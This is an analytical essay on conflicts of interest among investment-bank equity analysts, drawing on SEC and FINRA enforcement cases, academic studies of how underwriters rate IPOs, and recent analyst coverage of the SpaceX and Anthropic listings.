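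CSFB also advertised its analysts' loyalty. To win the IPO of Numerical Technologies, it gave the company a sales document whose research section was headlined "Easy Decision...Strong Buy." The IPO, in April 2000, earned CSFB more than $5.4 million. Its analyst then planned to start coverage with a buy rating, but a company official complained to a banker, who talked the analyst into a strong buy. In a document for another company, CSFB boasted that its analyst had kept a strong buy on a client after disappointing results, while analysts at other banks had lowered their ratings.

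The SEC alleged fraud in CSFB's research on two companies. One was Synopsys, which an analyst rated a strong buy from July 1999 to June 2000. He had wanted to lower the rating to buy, but bankers feared losing future business. In a May 2001 email, he complained of "unwritten rules" he had learned from bankers, which were to say nothing if he couldn't say something positive and to go along with other analysts. If analysts at other banks also follow the crowd, pressure on one of them can raise everyone's ratings. Comparing affiliated analysts with the rest would then understate the effect of banking on ratings.

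The other company was Digital Impact, an online marketing firm whose IPO had earned CSFB more than $5 million. CSFB kept a buy or strong buy rating on the stock as it fell from nearly $50 to less than $2. In 2001 a new analyst tried twice to drop coverage, and each time gave in when a banker asked for it to continue.

Some large investors received franker advice. CSFB rated Agilent, another IPO client, a buy, though its July 2000 report said this was "only in the most generous sense". A colleague later described the "Agilent Two-Step", in which an analyst published a buy rating but made sure by word of mouth that "everyone knows your position". Small investors presumably weren't told and had only the published rating.

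CSFB agreed to pay $150 million, half of it as a penalty, and another $50 million to fund independent research for its clients. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the SEC's *Credit Suisse First Boston LLC, f/k/a Credit Suisse First Boston Corporation* (2003).

### The price targets in these cases

The complaints mostly concern ratings, but they also cover price targets. Salomon set one of these for Focal Communications, a small telecom company that had paid it about $11.8 million in banking fees.

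| Bank and company | Date | Rating | Target | Share price | Implied return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill, InfoSpace | 20 October 2000 | 1-1 | $100 | About $20 | About 400% |
| Merrill, GoTo | 25 April 2001 | 2-1 | $18–19 | $11.57 | 56–64% |
| Salomon, Focal | 26 April 2000 | Buy | $110 | $34 | 224% |
| Salomon, Focal | 21 February 2001 | Buy | $30 | $15.50 | 94% |
| Salomon, Focal | 30 April 2001 | Buy | $15 | $6.48 | 131% |
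| CSFB, Winstar | 1 March 2001 | Strong buy | $79 | $12.50 | 532% |
| CSFB, Winstar | 3 April 2001 | Strong buy | $79 | $0.3125 | 25,180% |

(For Winstar, the SEC gave figures 100 percentage points higher, because it divided the target by the price without subtracting one.)

Focal complained about the February 2001 report, even though it repeated the buy rating. Grubman called Focal a pig and told two bankers that if he heard any more from the company, he would give it its proper rating, a 4. A lower target doesn't necessarily mean that an analyst is less optimistic. When Grubman halved Focal's target in April, the share price had already fallen by more than half, so the implied return rose.

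The bankers who objected to Grubman's downgrades apparently let him cut his targets. If that was typical, banking pressure affects ratings more than targets, and studies of ratings would overstate its effect on targets. One episode can't establish this, but it is a reason not to treat ratings and targets as interchangeable.

CSFB's $79 target for Winstar was more than 50% above any other firm's. The SEC said the target lacked a reasonable basis, but did not include it in the fraud charges. CSFB used "target price" to mean what Winstar would be worth in 12 months to a buyer who used CSFB's valuation method, not the price it expected the share to reach, and it didn't explain this to readers. In February 2001 one of its analysts had worked through Winstar's cash flows "to convince myself" that the company had enough money for the year, which suggests the analyst was worried but believed in the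 company, rather than lying. The SEC blamed pressure on analysts, but its account of Winstar quotes no banker asking for a high target. Simply failing to update the target would also have left it 25,180% above the share price, since the share lost 96% of its value in the three weeks before 3 April.

### How representative the emails are

Regulators picked these emails, which came from a period when technology investors had lost a great deal of money, to support their charges. An analyst who sends 20 emails a day, 250 days a year, writes 15,000 in three years. If one in a thousand looks damning, an investigator has 15 to quote. A careless insult about a stock is therefore weak evidence. The GoTo downgrade and the calls to Grubman are stronger evidence, because the SEC could set out the business at stake, the private view and the published rating in order. Even these cases don't show what share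 of ratings bankers influenced. Because the cases settled, no court tested the SEC's evidence at trial.

The complaints contain some evidence in the analysts' favor. Blodget's team and Grubman both vetoed banking deals that they couldn't support. This fits Spindler's argument that the conflicts helped investors on the whole. A bank that sold a company's shares risked lawsuits and its reputation if the company turned out badly, so its analyst's praise was credible evidence that the bank had found good news while investigating the company. The argument could hold on average, but Focal is a clear exception. Salomon had sold Focal's shares to the public, and Salomon's analyst still recommended them while privately thinking they deserved a rating of 4.

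Spindler also points out that the conflict was publicly known, and cites a federal judge who said so in 2003. The client who asked Blodget about banking fees plainly knew. But investors can know about the conflict without knowing which ratings are insincere. In 2000, Salomon's investment bankers ranked Grubman first among the firm's analysts, while the brokers who served individual customers ranked him last. According to the SEC, hundreds of those brokers wrote negative reviews, and many blamed investment banking for advice that had cost their clients money.

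### The Toys "R" Us case

The reforms of the early 2000s banned analysts from helping to pitch for banking business. In December 2014 FINRA, the successor to NASD, fined ten banks a total of $43.5 million for letting them do so. In 2010 the retailer Toys "R" Us and its private-equity owners had invited the banks to compete for roles in an IPO. They asked each bank's analyst to give a separate presentation, to check that the analyst and the bankers agreed on matters such as the company's value. The banks understood that these presentations would help decide who got the work.

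No analyst attended the bankers' own pitch meetings, as the law firm Davis Polk's *FINRA Settles with Wall Street Banks* (2014) notes, so the banks may have thought they were within the rules. But the analysts knew what was at stake. One at Citigroup wrote "I so want the bank to get this deal!", and one at Barclays wondered whether his "fumble" had lost the bank business (Kell (2014), *Ten banks fined $43.5 million over Toys ‘R’ Us IPO conflicts*). The fines ranged from $2.5 million for Needham to $5 million each for Barclays, Citigroup, Credit Suisse, Goldman Sachs and JP Morgan. All ten banks settled without admitting or denying the charges.

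In the Toys "R" Us case, the pressure came from the customer. FINRA found that all ten banks had offered the company favorable coverage, openly or by implication, in return for a role in its IPO, so a company could still get such offers years after the reforms. Toys "R" Us withdrew the IPO in 2013, and the banks never had to publish the promised coverage. There are therefore no ratings or price targets to show how far the analysts would have gone.

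## How underwriters' analysts rate newly listed companies

The enforcement cases can't show how common biased ratings were, so researchers have studied nearly all the IPOs in a given period. IPOs are useful for this because the underwriter's name is public and its analyst almost always covers the company afterwards.

The basic method is to compare the ratings that affiliated and unaffiliated analysts give to newly listed companies, then follow the shares to see whose advice did better. Researchers usually judge performance by the abnormal return, which is a share's return minus that of a benchmark, such as companies of similar size. Worse returns on the shares that affiliated analysts recommend suggest bias, while better returns suggest that those analysts have better information.

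### The IPOs of 1990 and 1991

In the best-known study of this kind, Michaely and Womack searched First Call's database of brokers' research for what analysts wrote about 391 US IPOs from 1990 and 1991 that had each raised at least $5 million. Almost half of the companies had no recommendation in the database in their first year. The other 200 received 360 recommendations. Only three were to sell, and none of those came from a lead underwriter, the bank in charge of the offering.

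Lead underwriters issued 112 new buy ratings and all other firms issued 102. In the first two months after the IPO, lead underwriters issued 75, which was 50% more than the 50 from other firms. Only five of those 125 ratings came before the 25-day quiet period ended. Companies expect their lead underwriter to start coverage early, and other firms can take their time, so the lead underwriters' head start proves little by itself and is less informative than the stock returns.

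| Period | Abnormal return, lead underwriters' buys | Abnormal return, other firms' buys | Gap in percentage points | Rough 95% range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the rating | −1.6% | 4.1% | 5.7 | 1 to 10 |
| Three days around the rating | 2.7% | 4.4% | 1.7 | −0.4 to 3.8 |
| Three months from the rating | 3.6% | 12.5% | 8.9 | 2 to 16 |
| Six months from the rating | 3.2% | 13.8% | 10.6 | −2 to 23 |
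| Twelve months from the rating | −5.3% | 13.1% | 18.4 | 3 to 34 |

(The last column follows from the test statistics that Michaely and Womack report.)

Lead underwriters tended to recommend shares that had been falling, while other firms recommended shares that had been rising. Michaely and Womack describe the lead underwriter's buy rating as a "booster shot" for a client whose shares are doing poorly. The pattern could also be innocent. An analyst who helped value a company at $18 a share may honestly think it a bargain at $14 and see no reason to recommend it at $28.

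Share prices rose less when the lead underwriter issued the buy rating, which is consistent with investors discounting its advice. But this is the weakest of the results, because the gap of 1.7 points could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for company size and the timing of the rating widened the gap to 2.8 points, which is significant only at the 10% level.

Over twelve months, investors who bought on the lead underwriter's advice trailed similar companies by about 5%, while those who bought on other firms' advice beat them by about 13%. After adjustments for size, timing and industry, the gap was 15.5 percentage points. This is the most useful figure for an investor because it is measured from when the investor could have acted on the advice.

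### The two-year gap

Michaely and Womack also report a much larger difference, which later writers often quote. They measured abnormal returns over two years from the IPO and grouped companies by who had recommended them during the first year. The 63 companies with buy ratings only from their lead underwriter had an average abnormal return of −18.1%. The average for the 44 with buy ratings only from other firms was 45.0%, about 63 percentage points higher. The medians were further apart, at −51.9% and 23.1%.

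No investor could have earned those 63 points by following analysts, because nobody could sort the companies until the year was over. Sorting afterwards can also create a gap even if analysts can't predict returns. Suppose half of all new shares gain 30% in their first few months, the other half lose 30%, and all of them then match the market. If outside analysts recommend only the shares that have already risen, their choices will be 60 points ahead of the rest when measured from the IPO, even though anyone who bought on their advice would have earned only the market return.

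This can't explain the whole gap. The gap was about 34 points after one year, when the sorting was complete, and it grew by about another 29 points during the second year. Even so, the twelve-month figure is the better measure of what the advice was worth.

The two-year returns also offer a clue about where the gap came from. Companies that both the lead underwriter and other firms recommended returned an average of 33.6%. When Michaely and Womack tested the two kinds of recommendation together, a buy from another firm predicted a return about 30 percentage points higher, while a buy from the lead underwriter made no statistically reliable difference. So the lead underwriter's recommendation had little predictive value, and the bad sign was the lack of a recommendation from any other firm.

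Selective coverage could explain some of this, because outside analysts can decline to cover a company they dislike and the underwriter's analyst usually can't. *IPO price formation and analyst coverage* (2024), which studied more recent IPOs, also found no evidence that affiliated analysts' decisions to cover a company vary with how the IPO was priced. But an analyst who has to cover a company can still rate it a hold. If lead underwriters' analysts had given hold ratings to companies they disliked as readily as outside analysts declined to cover them, their buy ratings should have performed about as well as the outsiders'.

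### Bias, better information or honest enthusiasm

Michaely and Womack tested whether lead underwriters simply had worse analysts. For each of the 14 largest underwriters, they compared its recommendations on IPOs it had led with its recommendations on IPOs led by other banks. For 12 of the 14, the recommendations on other banks' IPOs did better over the following year. If each bank had an even chance of going either way, 12 or more would do so only about once in 155 tries. The evidence is somewhat weaker than these odds suggest, because several banks could recommend the same share, and one big winner would then improve the results for all of them.

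The same research departments did better when their bank had not underwritten the offering, so it is hard to attribute the weaker results to a lack of skill. The evidence also counts against the theory that underwriters have superior information. If they did, share prices should react more strongly to their analysts' recommendations and returns afterwards should be better, but Michaely and Womack found no sign of either.

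Later evidence from a change in US law supports the same conclusion. The JOBS Act let certain analysts become more involved in IPOs without loosening the limits on how banks pay them. Dambra, Field and colleagues (2018), in *The Consequences to Analyst Involvement in the IPO Process*, found that these analysts became more optimistic and less accurate. Their forecasts should have improved if involvement mainly gave them better information. Investors who bought shares after these analysts started coverage lost more than 3% by the company's next earnings release.

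This evidence does not separate deliberate bias from honest enthusiasm. If companies hire the bank that likes them most, comparing each bank with itself would give the same result even if analysts faced no pressure. Michaely and Womack also raise a psychological explanation, that analysts see their own bank's IPOs much as parents see their children.

They tried to settle the matter by sending their results to 31 professionals in the business and asking whether strategic behavior or honest overvaluation better explained the results. Of the 26 who replied, 23 chose strategic behavior, including 10 of the 13 investment bankers. The bankers' answers are some evidence because they went against the bankers' own interest. But the respondents were judging other people's motives, and we can't determine from 26 opinions what share of the 18 points was deliberate.

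The twelve-month gap could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 34 points, so the harm to investors could be minor or severe. Of the 391 companies, 279 listed in 1991, when the Nasdaq index was climbing steeply, and their returns over the following year cover overlapping periods. The statistical tests treat each share as a separate piece of evidence, so the real uncertainty is probably wider. Two years of IPOs can show that lead underwriters' advice was worse in that market, but not that the gap holds in other periods. The study also covers only ratings, and how high anyone's price targets were can't be inferred from the shares' poor returns.

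### The boom years

*The Quiet Period Goes out with a Bang* (Bradley, Jordan and Ritter, 2003) studied IPOs from 1996 to 2000 and found that analysts started covering 76% of the companies as soon as the quiet period ended, almost always with a favorable rating. Those companies' shares beat the market by 4.1% over the five days around the end of the quiet period, compared with 0.1% for companies without coverage. The gain was larger when several analysts started coverage at once, but did not depend on whether one of them worked for the lead underwriter.

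Lead underwriters' ratings were only slightly more favorable than other analysts' ratings. On a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (sell), Bradley, Jordan and colleagues (2004) found in *The IPO Quiet Period Revisited* that lead underwriters' 1,089 ratings averaged 1.65 and the other 1,658 averaged 1.76. Only one of the 2,747 ratings was a 4, and none was a 5.

In *Analyst Behavior Following IPOs*, Bradley, Jordan and Ritter (2008) examined more than 7,400 recommendations that analysts made in the year after the IPOs of 1999 and 2000. After controlling for the timing and type of each recommendation, they found no evidence that investors discounted those from affiliated analysts.

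The studies disagree mostly because they compared different groups and measured different things. These differences make it look as if the disadvantage of affiliated advice vanished within a decade.

The first difference is the comparison group. A large IPO has one or more lead underwriters and several co-managers, which have a smaller role and a smaller share of the fees. Nearly all the ratings in the 2003 study came from analysts at these banks, because hardly anyone else starts coverage on the day the quiet period ends, so it compared two groups of affiliated analysts. The study gives good reason to doubt that lead underwriters are much worse than co-managers, but it provides little evidence on whether banking ties affect ratings. Michaely and Womack counted co-managers among the "other firms", which would tend to hide part of any effect.

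In *Analysts’ Advice on IPOs and Regulations*, Boissin, Madureira and Singh (2023) compared ratings of the same company by lead underwriters', co-managers' and unaffiliated analysts, so differences between companies couldn't affect the result. Their data covered 3,732 US IPOs from 1994 to 2014. Before US rules changed in July 2002, lead underwriters' ratings were 0.24 of a level more favorable than unaffiliated analysts' ratings, and co-managers' were 0.16 more favorable. A gap of 0.24 is equivalent to raising about one in four of the lead underwriters' ratings by a full level, such as from buy to strong buy.

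These numbers largely reconcile the earlier findings on ratings. Lead underwriters and co-managers were only 0.08 of a level apart, so a study that compared them with each other would find little. A study that compared lead underwriters with an equal mix of co-managers and unaffiliated analysts would find a gap of 0.16, rather than the 0.24 between lead underwriters and unaffiliated analysts. Affiliated analysts also seem to have been more optimistic than unaffiliated ones during the boom years, since most of the IPOs that Boissin and colleagues studied from before the rule change date from the period that Bradley and colleagues covered.

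In Germany, France and the United Kingdom, where the rules changed later, lead underwriters' ratings had been 0.47 of a level more favorable, so the pattern wasn't limited to the American banks in the enforcement cases.

Unusually, Boissin and colleagues also directly compared price targets from analysts with and without a banking tie. Before the rule change, the returns implied by affiliated analysts' targets for US IPOs showed a similar excess of optimism. This evidence is thinner than the evidence on ratings because the target data began only in 1999, and only 833 of the IPOs from before the change had a target.

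### Timing and what investors believed

The other main difference is in how share prices react. Investors in the 1996 to 2000 IPOs knew when the quiet period would end and expected favorable coverage from the underwriters, so they bought in advance. Prices rose 2.3% relative to the market in the two days before that date, but only 0.8% from the day itself to two days after.

A buy rating from an unaffiliated analyst four months later is more of a surprise, so more of its effect appears when it is published. A researcher comparing the two reactions could easily conclude that investors distrust affiliated analysts, when investors had simply expected the affiliated analyst's rating. Michaely and Womack adjusted for the number of days since the IPO but not for this date. The 2008 study therefore gives good reason to doubt their announcement result, which was already shaky.

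The 2003 study tested ratings and the price reaction around the quiet period, so it left open whether the shares that lead underwriters recommended went on to do worse. A price reaction shows what investors believed, and investors can be wrong. If investors in 1999 took affiliated analysts' advice at face value, they would have reacted to it as strongly as to anyone else's, even if it was poor.

Ratings also had little room to differ because almost every analyst said buy. Puckett (2004), a doctoral thesis on analysts' behavior after IPOs, found that lead underwriters' analysts were no more optimistic than others in their recommendations, but were more optimistic in their forecasts of long-term growth. A strong buy is the highest rating an analyst can give, while growth forecasts and price targets have no upper limit. Underwriters' analysts may therefore set more optimistic price targets than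 other analysts even where studies find no difference in ratings.

The crash changed investors' behavior sooner than analysts'. For 94 companies that went public between January 2001 and mid-July 2002, the average rating at the end of the quiet period was 1.62, slightly more favorable than during the boom. The shares' five-day gain fell to 1.4%, which Bradley and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. With so few IPOs, the smaller gain may be noise, but we would expect it if investors had stopped bidding up shares in response to favorable ratings they could predict.

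### Extra support for IPOs that start badly

James and Karceski (2006), in *Strength of analyst coverage following IPOs*, found that companies whose shares performed poorly after the IPO got higher price targets and more strong buy ratings, especially from analysts at the lead underwriter. This fits the idea that underwriters' analysts give booster shots to clients whose shares have done badly. The extra support typically lasted less than six months.

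A price target can also imply a high return after the share price falls even if the analyst isn't trying to support the share. If an analyst sets a target of $18 and never changes it, the implied return is zero when the share trades at $18, 29% at $14 and 80% at $10. Merrill's $100 target for InfoSpace may have been an example. Slow updating would affect all analysts, though, so it wouldn't by itself make lead underwriters' analysts differ from the others.

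Underwriters' analysts might be more favorable because they stubbornly believe in the company, having helped to set its original value. But their support fades within six months, which is a modest reason to prefer the booster-shot explanation, since a true believer has no particular reason to lose faith that soon. This isn't decisive, because an honest analyst could also change their mind after seeing a couple of earnings reports in that time.

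The support may raise share prices for a while. James and Karceski found that new companies' share prices rose more when their targets were high relative to the current price. In the earlier sample from 1990 and 1991, shares that only the lead underwriter recommended were 18.1% ahead of similar companies six months after the IPO, while shares with no recommendation were 4.8% ahead. By the end of the second year, the recommended shares were 18.1% behind and the others 2.3% behind, so investors who bought the recommended shares at six months and held them would have done worse than if they had bought similar companies.

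This finding is more specific than one of general optimism. It suggests that readers should be most careful with a lead underwriter's price target in the first months after a disappointing IPO, when the shares look cheapest against the offer price.

### SpaceX

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, listed on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share and raised $86 billion. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Citigroup and JPMorgan led the sale, and 18 other banks took part, according to 赵's article *静默期一结束，华尔街便迫不及待唱多SpaceX* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

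The quiet period for SpaceX's underwriters ended 25 days later, and many of them published their first reports on 7 July. Almost all of these recommended buying the shares, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street banks are sky-high about SpaceX, but investors remain cautious* (2026). The shares had closed at $160.42 the day before and were trading at around $152 that afternoon. They ended October at $134.72, 28 cents below the IPO price, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Closed October Below IPO Price After 8.7% Five-Session Drop* (2026).

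| Bank | Target | Implied return at $160.42 (6 July) | Rise still needed from $134.72 (30 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $205 | 28% | 52% |
| UBS | $210 | 31% | 56% |
| JPMorgan | $225 | 40% | 67% |
| Morgan Stanley | $300 | 87% | 123% |
| Raymond James | $800 | 399% | 494% |

It is too early to score any of these targets. A 12-month target from July 2026 runs until July 2027, JPMorgan's runs to the end of 2027, and Raymond James expects the shares to reach $800 "eventually", a forecast that can't be proved wrong because it has no deadline. The fall in the shares since July doesn't show bias either, because technology shares in general did badly in October and one company is too small a sample.

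Research on earlier IPOs would lead us to expect near-unanimous buy ratings, but these could reflect either honest enthusiasm or pressure. Researchers usually try to distinguish the two by comparing the ratings with those of unaffiliated analysts. This is harder when a deal has 23 underwriters, because few large Wall Street banks are left outside it. If the unaffiliated analysts work mostly at small firms, any difference in their views could reflect the kind of firm as much as the lack of a banking tie.

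The spread of targets is more informative than the ratings. The highest target is almost four times the lowest, although the banks were all valuing the same company on the same day. Morgan Stanley's scenarios ranged from $75 to $600. With that much genuine uncertainty, an analyst could add $50 to a target to please a client, and nobody outside the bank could detect it.

### Anthropic

The AI company Anthropic began trading on 19 November 2026, after an IPO at $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.92 by the close on 24 November. By then at least three firms were telling investors to buy. *Wall Street calls Anthropic ‘a steal’ and ‘generational opportunity’* (Chittum, 2026) reported price targets of $150 from Needham, $135 from Canaccord Genuity and $120 from Wedbush, which implied returns of 83%, 65% and 46%.

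Firms that publish ratings within days of an IPO are usually not among its underwriters, because underwriters' analysts normally wait for the quiet period to end. But timing is only a hint, and the proper check is the list of underwriters in the company's prospectus. Without that check, these early ratings don't belong in either group when comparing affiliated and unaffiliated analysts.

If the three firms had no part in the deal, their targets show that analysts can be very bullish without an underwriting fee. Their targets imply higher returns than those of Goldman Sachs, UBS and JPMorgan on SpaceX. But the firms may still want to underwrite future offerings. The underwriters of Anthropic's IPO shared $550 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO underwriting discount hits $550 million in SEC filing* (2026), and Needham was one of the banks that competed for the Toys "R" Us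 offering.

If Anthropic's underwriters wait 25 days, as SpaceX's did, their first reports will appear around 14 December. Readers will then be able to compare the underwriters' price targets with those published at about the same time by firms outside the deal.

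## Rating changes around later share sales, and whether they won business

A newly listed company has already chosen its bank by the time analysts start rating it. A listed company planning another share sale usually has several ratings before it chooses a bank, so researchers can compare what analysts published beforehand with which bank won the business. They can also see how long each analyst waits to change a rating. This research measured ratings and earnings forecasts, so it provides only indirect evidence about price targets.

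### Ratings and growth forecasts

Lin and McNichols (1998) compared analysts at the banks that handled companies' later share sales with unaffiliated analysts. The affiliated analysts gave more favorable ratings and forecast faster long-term growth, but their forecasts of near-term earnings were generally no higher. Dechow, Hutton and Sloan (2000) found that analysts' long-term growth forecasts were too high around share sales, and that analysts at the lead underwriters made the highest ones. Their forecasts were also higher when the company paid the bank larger fees. Fees and forecasts could be linked without any conflict of interest, since fast-growing companies need more money and so tend to pay larger fees.

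Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, report a similar pattern from their earlier work. Analysts with stronger conflicts of interest made higher long-term growth forecasts but not higher short-term earnings forecasts. Agrawal and Chen suggest that analysts fear an inflated short-term forecast would be exposed when the company next reports its earnings. Long-term growth forecasts take much longer to check.

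They regard 12-month price targets as fairly easy to check too, which would suggest that targets are less biased than ratings. But analysts use higher multiples for companies they expect to grow faster, so an inflated growth forecast can raise a price target even if next year's earnings forecast is realistic.

Comparing affiliated with unaffiliated analysts can mislead, because companies may hire banks whose analysts already favor them. Agrawal and Chen avoided this problem by looking at how much each brokerage firm depended on investment banking, regardless of which companies had hired it. They used revenue figures that 232 firms had filed with the SEC to test whether analysts gave higher ratings at firms that depended more on this business. An individual analyst has little control over the firm's mix of business. The measure also captures the hope of winning new clients, which a list of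 existing clients would miss.

One study compared 110,493 analyst ratings from 1994 to 2003 with the median rating for the same company. When banking's share of revenue at the analyst's firm was 12 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), the chance of an above-median rating rose by about 1.5 points, from 25.8% to 27.3%. The firm's dependence on trading commissions had a much smaller effect, of about 0.3 points per standard deviation.

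The 1.5-point effect is an average, so it could include much larger effects on some ratings, like those in the enforcement cases. The measure gives the same score to an analyst's ratings of a company that is about to sell shares and of one that never will. If banking pressure affected only one rating in ten, and raised the chance of an above-median rating by 15 points in those cases, the average effect would be 1.5 points. Comparing ratings with the median also misses any optimism that all analysts share.

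The effect of banking was about two-thirds larger between January 1996 and March 2000 than in the years after the stock market peaked. We would expect this if analysts came under more pressure when there were more fees to win. Firms that depended on banking may also have hired analysts who were more bullish during the boom, which would produce the same pattern in these data.

### Companies that institutions own

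Fund managers who own a lot of a company's shares have more reason to punish an analyst who misleads them about it. In *Conflicts of Interest in Sell-side Research* (2005), Ljungqvist, Marston and colleagues tested this idea on 6,337 non-financial companies, using data from 1994 to 2000.

Analysts gave higher ratings, relative to the consensus, when their bank had an existing relationship with the company or a large brokerage business. They gave lower ratings when institutions owned more of the shares, particularly when several institutions held large blocks. Their earnings forecasts for these companies were also more accurate.

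This suggests that pressure from investment banking does the most harm where small investors, who are least able to detect it, own most of the shares. But if the presence of institutional investors made all of a company's analysts equally cautious, the consensus rating would fall too, and comparing individual ratings with it would miss the effect.

### How long analysts wait to downgrade

An analyst can also help a client by being slow to publish bad news. O'Brien, McNichols and Lin (2005) measured how long analysts took to issue their first downgrade after a company sold shares.

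Researchers study how long analysts take to change a rating with a duration, or hazard, model, which estimates the fraction of ratings still in place that analysts change in each period. A rating that never changes counts as unchanged for as long as researchers can observe it. Simply averaging the delays wouldn't work because many ratings haven't changed by the time the data end. Leaving them out would keep only the analysts who acted quickly, and counting them as changed on the last day would make their delays too short.

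Suppose that affiliated analysts downgrade 4% of their remaining buy ratings each month and other analysts downgrade 6%. After a year, 61% of the affiliated analysts' buy ratings would still be in place, compared with 48% of the others'. Affiliated analysts would take about 17 months to downgrade half of their buy ratings, and other analysts about 11 months. A modest difference in the monthly rate can therefore leave investors with out-of-date advice for half a year longer.

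O'Brien and colleagues found that affiliated analysts were slower to downgrade companies from both buy and hold, and quicker to upgrade them from hold. The pattern appeared when they compared how the same analyst treated clients and other companies, and when they compared different analysts covering the same company. Slow analysts and companies with less bad news therefore don't fully explain it.

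Better information doesn't explain this well. An analyst who knows more about a company should be quicker to spot both trouble and good news, but affiliated analysts were quick only with good news. Honest enthusiasm is harder to rule out, because an analyst who believes in a company will need more convincing to downgrade it than to upgrade it.

The true gap may be wider than O'Brien and colleagues measured. Unaffiliated analysts were more likely to stop covering a company, which analysts tend to do when they have bad news. If some of them dropped companies they would otherwise have downgraded, counting only downgrades makes unaffiliated analysts look slower than they were.

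By contrast, Ljungqvist and colleagues' study of institutional ownership found little evidence that strong client relationships delayed downgrades after severe falls in share prices. Analysts did react faster when institutions owned more of the shares. The findings on client relationships may be compatible with those of O'Brien and colleagues. After a share price collapses, everyone can see that something is wrong, so keeping quiet does little for the client and makes the analyst look foolish. O'Brien and colleagues started from share sales, so their data would include many cases in which the bad news was less obvious.

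Investors behaved as if conflicted analysts held back bad news. In Agrawal and Chen's data, shares fell by an average of 4.3% relative to the market over the three days around the removal of a strong buy rating. The fall was about 0.4 percentage points larger for each standard deviation increase in how much the analyst's firm depended on investment banking, which suggests that investors took a downgrade more seriously when it went against the firm's interests.

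None of this shows that affiliated analysts were slow to cut their price targets. Jack Grubman lowered his targets for several telecom companies in 2001 but kept their buy ratings, so a study of downgrades would count him as not having reacted yet.

### Whether favorable ratings won the lead role

AT&T gave Salomon a lead role in its wireless share sale after Salomon's analyst, Jack Grubman, upgraded AT&T's stock. To find out whether this was typical, researchers need to include banks whose analysts were just as favorable but that didn't win the business.

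In *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates*, a 2003 draft of an article published in 2006, Ljungqvist and colleagues examined 16,625 US offerings (5,908 equity and 10,717 debt) from December 1993 to June 2002. For each offering, they listed the banks that could plausibly have won the business, about 24 on average. They measured how favorable each bank's rating of the company was compared with other banks' ratings, and whether its analyst had recently upgraded the company by more than others had.

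Analysts at the winning banks were slightly more favorable on average, but this is weak evidence of what won the business. Suppose a bank competes for 200 share sales. In 100 of them, the company already likes the bank, which wins 40% of the time whatever its analyst publishes. In the other 100, the bank wins 5% of the time. The analyst can sense which companies are friendly, and upgrades half of them but only a tenth of the rest.

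| | Contests | Wins expected | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst upgraded the company | 60 | 20.5 | 34% |
| Analyst did not upgrade it | 140 | 24.5 | 18% |

The company's private preference causes both the upgrade and the win here, so upgrades seem to double the bank's chances of winning the business even though they have no effect.

To deal with this, Ljungqvist and colleagues looked for factors that would affect an analyst's behavior without directly affecting the company's choice of bank. One was a surge in offerings across the whole market, which gives bankers more to gain from pressing analysts. They used such factors to predict how aggressive each analyst would be, then tested whether this predicted aggressiveness was related to winning business. In the example, a busy market might lead the analyst to upgrade 20 more companies of each kind. The bank would win no more business,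 which would show that the upgrades had not helped.

They also had to correct for selective coverage, because banks rate only the companies they cover. They first estimated how likely each bank was to cover each company, based on their past dealings, the bank's market share, its coverage of the industry and similar factors. A bank that covers a company it would normally ignore probably has a reason that the data don't record, such as a plan to win the company's business. Analysts' ratings were more aggressive in these unlikely cases. Without a correction, the effect of that hidden reason could be mistaken for an effect of the rating.

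When Ljungqvist and colleagues treated upgrades as if analysts made them without regard to the business at stake, upgrades appeared to help banks win equity deals. When they corrected for this, a bank whose analyst had upgraded the company more aggressively was less likely to win. This was also true after 1997, and they found no sign that the boom years of 1999 and 2000 were different.

For debt deals, more favorable ratings reduced a bank's chances of winning the business, and upgrades made no difference. Among winning banks that covered the company, only 32.8% of ratings were strong buys.

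The result changes sign after the correction, so it depends heavily on the correction's assumptions, which are open to question. One of the factors the 2003 draft used in its prediction was the accuracy of the analyst's earnings forecasts. If companies prefer banks with accurate analysts, accuracy affects their choice directly and doesn't belong in the prediction. The factors were also too weak to show whether the level of a bank's rating, as opposed to a recent upgrade, mattered in equity deals. The draft therefore gives more reason to doubt that upgrades won much business than to believe that they lost it.

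Past relationships with the company mattered most in winning its equity deals. Banks that covered the company and won its deal had, on average, handled 46.3% of the equity it had raised over the previous five years. Having lent to the company or owning some of its shares also helped.

Having an All-Star analyst cover the company also improved a bank's chances of winning share sales, which supports Ljungqvist and colleagues' argument about reputation. A company selling shares needs a bank that investors will believe, and an analyst who praises every potential client adds little to a bank's credibility. Reputation matters less when a company sells bonds, because investors are less uncertain about what the bonds are worth. All-Star coverage reduced a bank's chances of winning debt deals.

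The study provides little evidence about ordinary IPOs. Few companies have any ratings before they go public, so banks offer them a promise of favorable coverage, as in the Toys "R" Us case, which researchers can't observe in a ratings database. Ratings do exist when a company that analysts already cover sells part of its business, as AT&T did with its wireless business, but aggressive ratings didn't help banks win those sales either. AT&T's scoring of the banks is still good evidence about that one sale, but the wider data suggest that it wasn't typical.

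### Smaller roles as a way in

If optimism didn't win lead roles, bankers may have pressed for it to win co-manager roles instead. A lead underwriter with a long relationship with a company is hard to replace, but the company can also appoint several co-managers. They earn less than the lead but get to know the company. By 2000 the average lead bank was working with 46 different co-managers a year on equity deals, up from about five in 1970.

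*Scaling the Hierarchy* (Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, 2009) found that favorable research helped banks win co-manager appointments, and that covering the company also helped, whatever the analyst's opinion. The detailed figures come from the paper's 2007 draft, which covers 8,303 offerings with co-managers and treats the 50 largest underwriters as candidates.

| Change, for equity deals | Chance of becoming a co-manager before | Chance after |
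|---|---|---|
| The bank covers the company | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| A covering bank's rating is one standard deviation more favorable | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| A covering bank's upgrade is one standard deviation more aggressive | 34.1% | 39.3% |

(The 34.1% is higher than the 17.3% because banks that cover a company tend to have other advantages, such as having worked for it before.)

A bank gained 15 percentage points by covering a company, but only three to five more by having a noticeably more favorable analyst.

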